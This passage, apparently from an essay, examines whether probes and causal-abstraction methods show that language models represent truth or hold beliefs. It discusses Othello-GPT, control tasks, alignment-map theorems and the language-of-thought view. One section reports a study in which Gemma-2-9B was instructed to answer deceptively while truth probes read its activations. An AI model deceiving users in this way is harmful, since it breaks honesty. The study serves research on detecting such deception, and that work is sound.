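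Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech whether or not the layer represents parts of speech.

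To adapt the method to truth, we have to attach the random labels to something that recurs across statements. If every statement is unique and gets its own coin flip, no probe can do better than chance on new statements, so the control is uninformative. We could instead flip one coin for each city and give the result to every statement about that city, whether true or false. A probe that did well on those labels would be recognising cities and remembering the label for each.

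Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

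A control score depends on the network as well as the probe, because to give "dog" its random label, a probe has to identify the word from the network's activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates what high selectivity shows in saying it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model to do the task scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the paper ranked it the least prone to learning the task itself.

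### Counting the bits

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much effort was needed to achieve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the length of a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits. This takes one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p is 0.95.

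Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, though, so the message needs extra bits to convey it. In the online code, Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed. She and Bob then each train the same kind of probe on those labels. Alice uses hers to compress the next batch, and Bob uses his to decode it. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has the full set.

The table compares two invented labellings of 16 true-or-false statements, split into batches of four, four and eight. For simplicity, we assume that the probe gives every correct label in a batch the same probability.

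| Batch | Easy labelling: p | Bits | Hard labelling: p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 1–4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Statements 5–8 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 3.45 |
| Statements 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 4.97 |
| Total | | 5.88 | | 12.42 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. After training on all 16 statements, a large enough probe might be equally accurate on both labellings, but the second labelling took more than twice as many bits because the probe needed more examples to find the pattern. In Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the bits this takes count towards the total.

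Voita and Titov tested code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large probe on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the real labels took fewer kilobits to send, 163 compared with 267 using the variational code and 173 compared with 302 using the online code. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the ten probe designs tested, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

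A short code doesn't show that training put the pattern there. On another set of part-of-speech data, the labels took 483 kilobits to send from the lowest layer alone and 209 from the layer above. When Voita and Titov replaced all the weights above the lowest layer with random ones, the second figure rose only to 273. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore accounted for 210 of the 274 kilobits saved, and we can credit the other 64 to what ELMo learned.

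### Extracting and learning

Hewitt and Liang began with the question of whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in the representation or just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that the choice is a false one. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R,

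$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. If half of all statements are true, H(T) is one bit, and every lossless layer carries that whole bit, whatever the network does. Real probes can only underestimate this quantity. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, so on this account there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

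Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A lookup table that returns the label each word had in training solves these tasks without any learned weights, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They point out that knowing a language partly depends on memory, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion depends on treating mutual information as what probes should measure, and mutual information doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted copy of a text contains exactly as much information about the text as a plain copy does, because someone with unlimited time and the right key could decode it. A network's later layers can do only a limited amount of computation. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later processes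 can easily use. They recommend that future work study this "ease of extraction", which in their view nobody had properly defined. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of it, because a probe with a single hidden layer can compute almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

Code length is a better candidate because it penalises probes for their size or for the number of examples they need. But no point on its scale separates extracting information from learning the task. Another argument is that a probe is fair if the model's next layer could compute the same thing. This doesn't supply a dividing line either, because each layer of a language model contains a small network with a hidden layer, so many probes with one hidden layer would also count as fair. Researchers can therefore defend comparisons, such as real labels against random ones or a trained network against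 an untrained one, but they can't point to a principled threshold below which decoding is trivial.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Many researchers would instead justify linear probes by the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space, or more generally as flat subspaces of it. If this were true without exception, a linear probe would miss nothing. But Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem shows why it matters whether alignment maps are restricted, point out that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect linear encoding. They also cite several studies that found concepts encoded nonlinearly. A linear probe may therefore fail because the information is absent, because it is encoded nonlinearly, or because the researchers chose the wrong labels, as happened with Othello-GPT.

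In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. They trained a second model without the games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorising whole games can't explain the result.

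Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. On a network with random weights, the best linear probe got 26.7% wrong, so training the network had made little difference. Only probes with a hidden layer reached the error rate of 1.7%, and on the random network they got at least 25.4% wrong.

That last figure is good evidence against Goldstein and Levinstein's alternative, in which the probe has learned the rules of Othello for itself. It amounts to Aaronson's test, since probes of the same size, trained in the same way, failed on a random network. (The test isn't perfect, because a random network may store the moves in a less convenient form.) The more complex probe was more informative here. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form, whereas a researcher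 who accepted only linear decoders would have concluded that it did not represent the board at all.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. On black's turn, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours", and on white's turn the labels swap.

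| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, suppose a network has one number that is +1 if the disc on e4 is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another that is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Whose disc | Whose turn | Activation | Colour of the disc |
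|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black's | (1, 1) | black |
| mine | white's | (1, −1) | white |
| yours | black's | (−1, 1) | white |
| yours | white's | (−1, −1) | black |

The four activations are the corners of a square. "Mine" and "yours" lie on opposite sides, so a straight line divides them. The black discs are at one pair of opposite corners and the white discs at the other, so no line can separate them. To get the colour, a decoder has to multiply the two numbers, which a weighted sum can't do.

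Further evidence suggests that the network works in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found parts of the attention mechanism that attended only to one player's moves. When they pushed the activations along the probe's directions to flip or remove a disc, the model's moves changed to match the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven kinds of language model on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

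Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories to someone looking at a board. Their other example is a network that models the physical world and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A physicist could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance, so the physicist could equally call it a linear representation of distance squared, and nothing in the neuron determines which description is right.

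So a decoder is simple only relative to the contents we ask it to find. Goodman made the same point about scientific hypotheses. He defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" as the reverse. We find "all emeralds are green" simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as grue before the date and bleen after it, so green would seem to them the more complicated property.

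Aaronson doesn't think that complexity theory solves this riddle, but he suggests separating how fast a hypothesis grows as the problem gets larger from how much fixed overhead it carries. This distinction helps a little with probes. Translating between "mine" and "black" requires only one more fact, whose turn it is, and this overhead is the same for every square in every game. Choosing between vocabularies this close can't make a waterfall count as a chess player. But the choice can still determine whether a linear probe succeeds, as it did here, and it leaves open which of two closely related contents a state has.

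### Which linear properties do equivalent models share?

Two networks can produce identical outputs from different activations. If one might have a truth direction that the other lacks, that direction begins to look like an accident of how one model was built. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* when two such networks can differ in this way.

Write f(x) for the final vector that a model computes from a text x, and g(y) for the vector that it stores for each token y. The model's probability for y as the next token is proportional to

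$$\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)$$

If we stretch or rotate every f(x) with an invertible matrix and apply the compensating transformation to every g(y), the products and all the model's predictions stay the same. A linear probe can also give the same results after this change, because we can adjust its weights to compensate. Earlier work had shown that two models with the same predictions can differ only in this way when both use every dimension of the same space to make predictions.

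Real models may not use every dimension. Suppose f(x) consists of two numbers, and the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Suppose also that every token's vector has a zero in the second place. The second number then has no effect on any prediction, so we could replace it with random noise without changing the output. A linear truth probe would succeed on the original model and fail on the altered one.

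Marconato and colleagues show that this pattern is general. If two models make the same predictions, the components of their representations that affect those predictions match up to an invertible linear transformation, and the other components may differ arbitrarily. If a linear property lies in the components that affect predictions, either all models with those predictions have it or none do. Other linear properties may hold in only some of these models. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but not in another with the same predictions.

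The theorem uses an unusual definition of linear probing. From a text alone, the probe has to reproduce the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" if the text were followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" If the question were "Is this statement true?", the probe would recover the model's answer, whether or not the statement was true. The theorem also requires predictions that match exactly on every possible text, and it applies to the final vector, whereas truth probes usually read an earlier layer.

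Within those limits, the theorem removes one worry about linear probes, because a property that all equivalent models share isn't a quirk of one set of weights. But equivalent models share these properties because their predictions determine them, so the properties offer little help in finding a belief that never affects what the model would say. An interpretationist should be content with that. A representationalist might reply that no tester can try every prompt, and that reading an activation may be the quickest way to learn what the model would answer.

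### Sorting and content

If a linear probe generalises, beats its control task and fails on an untrained network, that is good evidence that the states it labels "true" form a group in the trained network, and that the probe's maker didn't create the group by choosing a clever decoder. Neither the rock nor the encyclopaedia meets these conditions.

What the group means is a separate question, and Othello shows that the decoder's simplicity does little to answer it. Rotating the board by 180 degrees moves e4 to d5 and C5 to F4, but the starting position stays the same and every legal game is still legal. Since Othello-GPT receives its moves as arbitrary tokens, we can take the token for C5 to mean F4 and reinterpret the other tokens by the same rotation. The probe output that Nanda and colleagues read as "mine on e4" then means "mine on d5", and it is just as accurate. The probe is the same,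 with the same weights and code length. This is Putnam's permutation argument applied to an actual network, and no limit on the decoder's complexity could block it.

For a game, it is reasonable to say that the two readings differ only in what we call the squares. This is harder to accept for truth, where the difference between rival readings, such as "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners", matters. To tell such readings apart, researchers need statements that the readings classify differently, or evidence about how the network uses the states once it has sorted them.

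## The view that a decoded state must do causal work

Many philosophers hold that an internal state has its content because of its role in a larger system, which includes both its causes and its effects. If they are right, even a simple decoder that generalises supplies only half of the evidence, because it shows which inputs lead to a state but not what the network does with it.

Jacqueline Harding's conditions for representation make this idea testable on a neural network. As Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard summarise them in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

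A linear probe can decode a value that has no effect on the network's output, so a successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information. The probe's accuracy also can't distinguish misrepresentation by the network from an error in the probe. If a probe labels "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" true, either the network is in the wrong state or the probe has the wrong weights.

To meet the use condition, a state must have its effects because of the information it carries. A dictionary can hold a door open, but its definitions have nothing to do with that. Similarly, a state that carries information about truth might affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to that information.

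### What a probe reads and what moves the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested whether a truth probe reads the same things that drive a model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer deceptively. They read the activation at layer 20, just before the model answered "True" or "False". Their probe, a single direction w, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

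They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units to break each activation into parts. Each unit i has a fixed direction d_i and a level of activity f_i, and the activation h is roughly the sum of the products f_i d_i. The probe's output is therefore roughly

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the units in two ways: by how closely d_i lines up with the probe, and by how much a small change in f_i would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 units on each list had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, but the other 88 units most aligned with the probe were missing from the second list.

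To test the units directly, they subtracted 16 at a time from the activation and let the model continue.

| Units removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, counting activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
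| Chosen at random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the units best aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than three times as much as removing the units that ranked high on both lists, but it changed only half as many answers.

This result is narrower than the paper's title. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something that lies along it. The researchers also used the probe to choose the group of units that changed the most answers, considering each unit's activity as well as its direction. The result therefore counts only against judging a unit by the probe's weights alone. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one main probe. The reward-trained Gemma model whose answers hardly responded to a push along its truth direction is a better candidate for information that a model holds but doesn't use.

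Even the 18.1% leaves it unclear whether the model uses information about truth. In one run of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710. Removing the 16 units that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues conclude that the removed units supply evidence for "True". But units that pushed the model towards the word "True", whatever the statement, could produce the same pattern. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need a hypothesis about how the model works that predicts which answers should change.

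### The same/different circuit

Causal abstraction is a way to make such hypotheses exact. Researchers write down an algorithm the network might be running, change one of the algorithm's variables, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two squares and two circles, because the objects match in both pairs, and also for a square with a circle and a star with a moon, because the objects differ in both pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it.

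A natural algorithm for the task has seven variables. A1 to A4 are the objects, which we can simplify to 0s and 1s. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they don't, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C, the answer, is 1 if B1 and B2 match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small neural network that implements this circuit. Its inputs are x1 to x4, and its first layer has four units:

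$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,\,x_4-x_3)$$

If x1 and x2 match, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. The units h3 and h4 treat the second pair in the same way. A second layer and an output unit then compute

$$y=\max\big(0,\ |(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)|-0.99\,(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)\big)$$

This is 0.01 if just one of the pairs matches and 0 otherwise.

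| Circuit variable | Network units | How to translate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4 | same number |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0, otherwise 0 |

In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. In the circuit, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. In the network, h1 to h4 are (0, 0, 1, 0) and y is 0.01, which also translates to C = 0.

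If we set B2 to 1 and change nothing else, B1 and B2 match, so the circuit's answer changes to 1. To make the corresponding change in the network, we run it on an input whose second pair matches, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), and copy the resulting values of h3 and h4 into the original run. Both values are 0, so y becomes 0, and the network's answer also changes to 1. Researchers call this kind of copying between runs an interchange intervention.

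The match holds only for states that the network can reach. Setting h3 and h4 both to 1 would also make them equal, but y would then be 0.02 and the answer would stay at 0. No input can produce that state, because x3 − x4 and x4 − x3 can't both be positive, so the mapping doesn't need to cover it.

In general, let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on L. The map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

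$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where Run gives the values of all the variables at the end. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we get the same values either way.

### How the middle variable could be wrong

In this circuit, B2 meets all of Harding's conditions for representing whether the second pair matches. It carries that information, and the circuit uses it to reach the answer. It can also misrepresent the pair. If A3 and A4 are both 1 but someone sets B2 to 0, B2 represents the objects as different, and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

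In that case an experimenter causes the error. The problem is harder when the network makes errors on its own. Suppose a trained network fits the circuit except that it treats a star and an asterisk as the same, and so answers some questions wrongly. It seems natural to say that its state for B2 misrepresents the star and asterisk as matching. But the network also perfectly fits a second circuit, whose middle variable means "the same, or a star and an asterisk". If we interpret the network using that circuit, its state represents an odd property correctly.

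Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation may depend on our preferring some less accurate algorithms to more accurate ones. They suggest we might do so because the larger system treats the wrong answers as mistakes and tends to correct them, or because the simpler algorithm better predicts what the network does elsewhere. The same choice arises for truth. If a state is active for both true statements and popular misconceptions, we can say either that the model has some false beliefs or that it accurately tracks what sounds right.

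### Searching a trained network

In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same/different task and found that no grouping of its units matched the circuit's variables. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of a set of units. The function that transforms the activations is called an alignment map, and it must be reversible so that researchers can transform an activation, change part of it and transform it back.

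Researchers usually find the map by training it with a procedure called distributed alignment search. To look for B2, they run the network on a base input and on a source input. They translate both activations with the map, replace the base run's coordinates for B2 with the source run's, translate the result back and let the network finish. If the network's answer differs from the one the algorithm gives after the same swap, the procedure adjusts the map and tries again with other inputs. The map's score is the share of held-out swaps that produce the algorithm's answer, and guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task.

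The result depends on which maps are allowed, as another of Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuits shows. Its variable D1 is 1 if the first pair matches. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, C copies D2, and no other variable depends on D1. Suppose we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. On every input, B1 and B2 then have the same values as in the original circuit. But to imitate setting B1 to 0, we have to set D1 to 0 and also rewire D2 so that it outputs 1 when the second pair differs. If we count that as a single intervention on B1, this circuit implements the original one, even though its output never depends on D1.

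### Any algorithm on any network

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
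3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
4. The network is big enough. Its layers must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already does the task correctly.

These are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights is lossless with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

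The proof first lists the activations that ordinary runs produce, which is possible because the inputs can be listed. It then builds an alignment map under which no two listed activations share a value in any coordinate. Such a map exists because there are far more real numbers than places in any list. Each coordinate is therefore enough to identify the input, so one can work out from the coordinate for B2 alone whether the input's second pair matches.

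Now suppose we swap the coordinate for B2 from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 1, 1, 0). No ordinary run produces the resulting combination, so the map can still translate it back into any unused activation. The swapped coordinate identifies the source input, where the second pair matches, and the others identify the base input, where the first pair matches. The algorithm must therefore output "yes", so the map sends the combination to an activation that makes the network output "yes". By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, there are uncountably many such activations, so the map never has to use one twice.

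The resulting map passes every swap, including those that produce states the network would never otherwise enter. This is a much stronger result than Putnam had for his rock. But the network only has to provide a distinct activation for each input and some activation that leads to each answer. The map supplies everything else by looking up what the algorithm would have output.

### What the maps could fit in practice

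The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training could find it. To test how well training could find such a map, Sutter and colleagues compared alignment maps of increasing power. The simplest selected groups of units, the next could rotate the activation space, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

The first experiments used small three-layer networks trained on the same/different task, where each object was a list of four numbers. With rotations, the circuit was easier to find in the early layers than in the third, as earlier work had reported. The nonlinear maps fit almost perfectly in every layer. The most powerful maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks.

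Every kind of map scored only about 50% on one algorithm, whose middle variable is a copy of the first object and which does the rest of the calculation in a single step. The network still retained information about the first object, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. The nonlinear map seems to have lacked the capacity to use those differences. It fitted over 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but never more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

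The distances between activations suggest why. Sutter and colleagues compared inputs in which the same pairs matched with inputs in which different pairs matched. Among the inputs themselves, the closest two with different matches were about twice as far apart as the closest two with the same matches. By the third layer, the ratio was about 45. The network had squeezed together inputs that differed only in details it didn't need, such as which object came first. So a powerful map of limited size can be sensitive to what a network has learned, although the theorem's unlimited map isn't.

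The language-model experiments used sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's single middle variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the model then picks the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

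At every size, the algorithm could be aligned perfectly with a model with random weights. It could also be aligned, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410M model through training. The model began to do the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Weaker nonlinear maps reached a perfect fit only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own performance, which makes linear maps seem like the better tool. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may have been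 learning part of the task.

In the most direct test, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task was to answer "yes" if pairs one and two both match or pairs two and three both match. One algorithm computes each of those two conditions and then combines them. Another checks whether pair two matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate variables. The researchers trained some networks to encode the first algorithm's variables in their second layer and others to encode the second algorithm's variables there.

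| Algorithm trained into the network | Map | Fit to that algorithm | Fit to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions, then combine | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| Pair two and at least one other | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Either | nonlinear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the nonlinear maps did not distinguish between the two algorithms. These scores come from held-out swaps, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem.

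### The reply from prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They are willing to say that the network implements every one of these algorithms. Someone who wants to control the network can use the map, because each change to a variable has the effect that the algorithm specifies. But they think a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything.

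This is a large concession, because building the theorem's map requires first working out what the algorithm would answer for each combination of runs. Aaronson's objection to using a waterfall to play chess therefore applies here too.

Their positive proposal is more persuasive. If we wanted only to describe one network on a fixed set of inputs, they say, a perfect mapping would seem to be enough. But we nearly always want more, because we see only a sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will respond to further training, and most tasks are too open-ended to list. An explanation should therefore help us predict behaviour we haven't yet observed.

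Suppose a child passes the same/different test with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child is using the circuit, we should expect success with arrows too, because the child only has to register the arrows as A3 and A4 for B2 to work as it did with the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we called B2 never represented sameness in general. A network can assimilate a new input in this way only if it computes with the variables we found. A map that assigns serial numbers to known activations has no entry for a new input.

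Sutter and colleagues' own paper contains evidence for this reply. In the main experiment with the mango sentences, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the researchers tested on names absent from the map's training data, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model, even with a nonlinear map. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still fitted perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that could do the task from the one that couldn't, even when nonlinear maps were allowed.

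Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find a model's variables for tasks such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. These variables helped predict how the model would do on variants of the tasks, such as prices in Turkish lira, where other prediction methods could fail.

It is less clear how new the inputs need to be. The networks with a known algorithm fitted the rival on fresh examples of the usual kind, and nobody can say in advance which change of names, shapes or currencies would reveal the mismatch. Failure on new inputs counts heavily against a mapping, but success counts less in its favor because the mapping might still fail after another change.

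### Linear maps can mislead too

Later work has found problems even with linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. An alignment map can still make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb.

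To illustrate with invented numbers, let g be the extra neuron's value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive value gives "are".

| Run | g | n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| "The man", with g from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

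The map describes each activation by g and n − g, which is a valid linear change of coordinates. An experimenter copies g, which is 1, from the second run into the first and holds n − g at 0. This makes n equal to 1 in the original coordinates, so the verb becomes "are". The model has one state that registers gender and another that controls the verb, and only the map connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, even if the two are unrelated. The same is true of rotations under stricter assumptions.

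They then found parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Pythia-1B, a swap could make the verb's number follow the subject's gender, including on held-out sentences. Their second case is more worrying because it involves an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When adding 27 and 64, a model might store a separate variable for whether to carry the one. If so, changing that variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of such sums right, they used a map to find two dimensions where swaps had this effect. But when they removed those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% right, about the same as after removing two dimensions at random.

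The model evidently didn't need those dimensions to add. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The researchers could even make the same information about carrying change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no theory of addition would predict. Harding's use condition concerns information that the network itself uses, but a swap may show only that an experimenter can put it to use.

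Removal is therefore a valuable check on swapping. Gemma's truth direction did better on this check than the carrying dimensions, because removing the direction changed 18.1% of answers. This supports the claim that the direction does causal work, but it doesn't show whether its effect depends on truth or on a tendency to answer "True".

Other recent papers address the problem through definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using only linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, which limits how far a map can amplify a faint signal. It notes that several alignments can still fit the same pair of models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this doesn't show where in the network any variable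 is represented, which researchers need to know to locate a belief.

### Is representation relative to what we want to explain?

If a mapping is justified by what it explains, and what makes an explanation good depends on who wants it and why, then what a network represents may seem to depend on us. Geiger, Harding and Icard come close to accepting this. They say that claims about representation are deeply intertwined with our explanatory aims, and that the right limits on mappings may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

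Some of this dependence on our choices is harmless. We choose whether to test a mapping on new names or new currencies, but whether it still holds depends on the network. Chalmers gave a similar reply to Searle about computation.

Misrepresentation is harder to treat in this way, because the choice of description determines whether the network has made an error. For the network that treats a star and an asterisk as the same, the circuit with the odd middle variable predicts current behaviour exactly, and under that description the network represents the pair correctly. The simple circuit may be better for predicting behaviour after further training, if training is likely to remove the exception, but under that description the network misrepresents the pair. People using different circuits can both be right about the behaviour they are trying to predict.

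A realist about representation will want something in the network to settle which of the rival descriptions is correct. A tendency to correct the mistake would settle it, and so might facts about how the network learned the task, which Geiger, Harding and Icard also think matter for prediction. To establish either, researchers would have to study more than a single layer at a single moment. For a truth probe, they would need cases where the rival descriptions predict different behaviour. If a model's state is active for a popular misconception, researchers could give the model good evidence against the misconception and see whether the state changes while the model still correctly predicts what most people would say. If it does, "true" describes the state better than "widely believed", whatever the researchers' purpose. If the two descriptions predict the same result in every such test, researchers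 can't use evidence about causal work to choose between them.

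## The view that beliefs are internal sentences, and how to count them

A network uses many states that nobody would call beliefs, so evidence that it uses a state doesn't show that the state is a belief. According to the version of representationalism that the philosophers Hartry Field and Jerry Fodor developed in the 1970s and 1980s, believing something means having an internal sentence that has that content and plays the right functional role. Applying this view to a network requires a rule for when two of its states are the same sentence, and it is hard to find a rule that doesn't assume the answer.

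### The belief box

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives a formula for the proposal, citing Field's work of 1978 and Fodor's of 1987. For belief, it amounts to this:

$$S \text{ believes that } P \iff \text{there is an } m \text{ such that } R(S,m) \text{ and } m \text{ means that } P$$

Here S is the believer, m is an internal sentence, and R is a computational relation specific to belief. Philosophers often say that m is in S's "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the box is a metaphor for whatever computational role belief sentences turn out to have, so it needn't be a physical compartment.

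In the formula, attitudes such as belief and hope differ in R, the relation a person has to an internal sentence. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Angie, who has the same internal sentence whether she believes or hopes that David stole a candy bar, but stands in a different relation to it.

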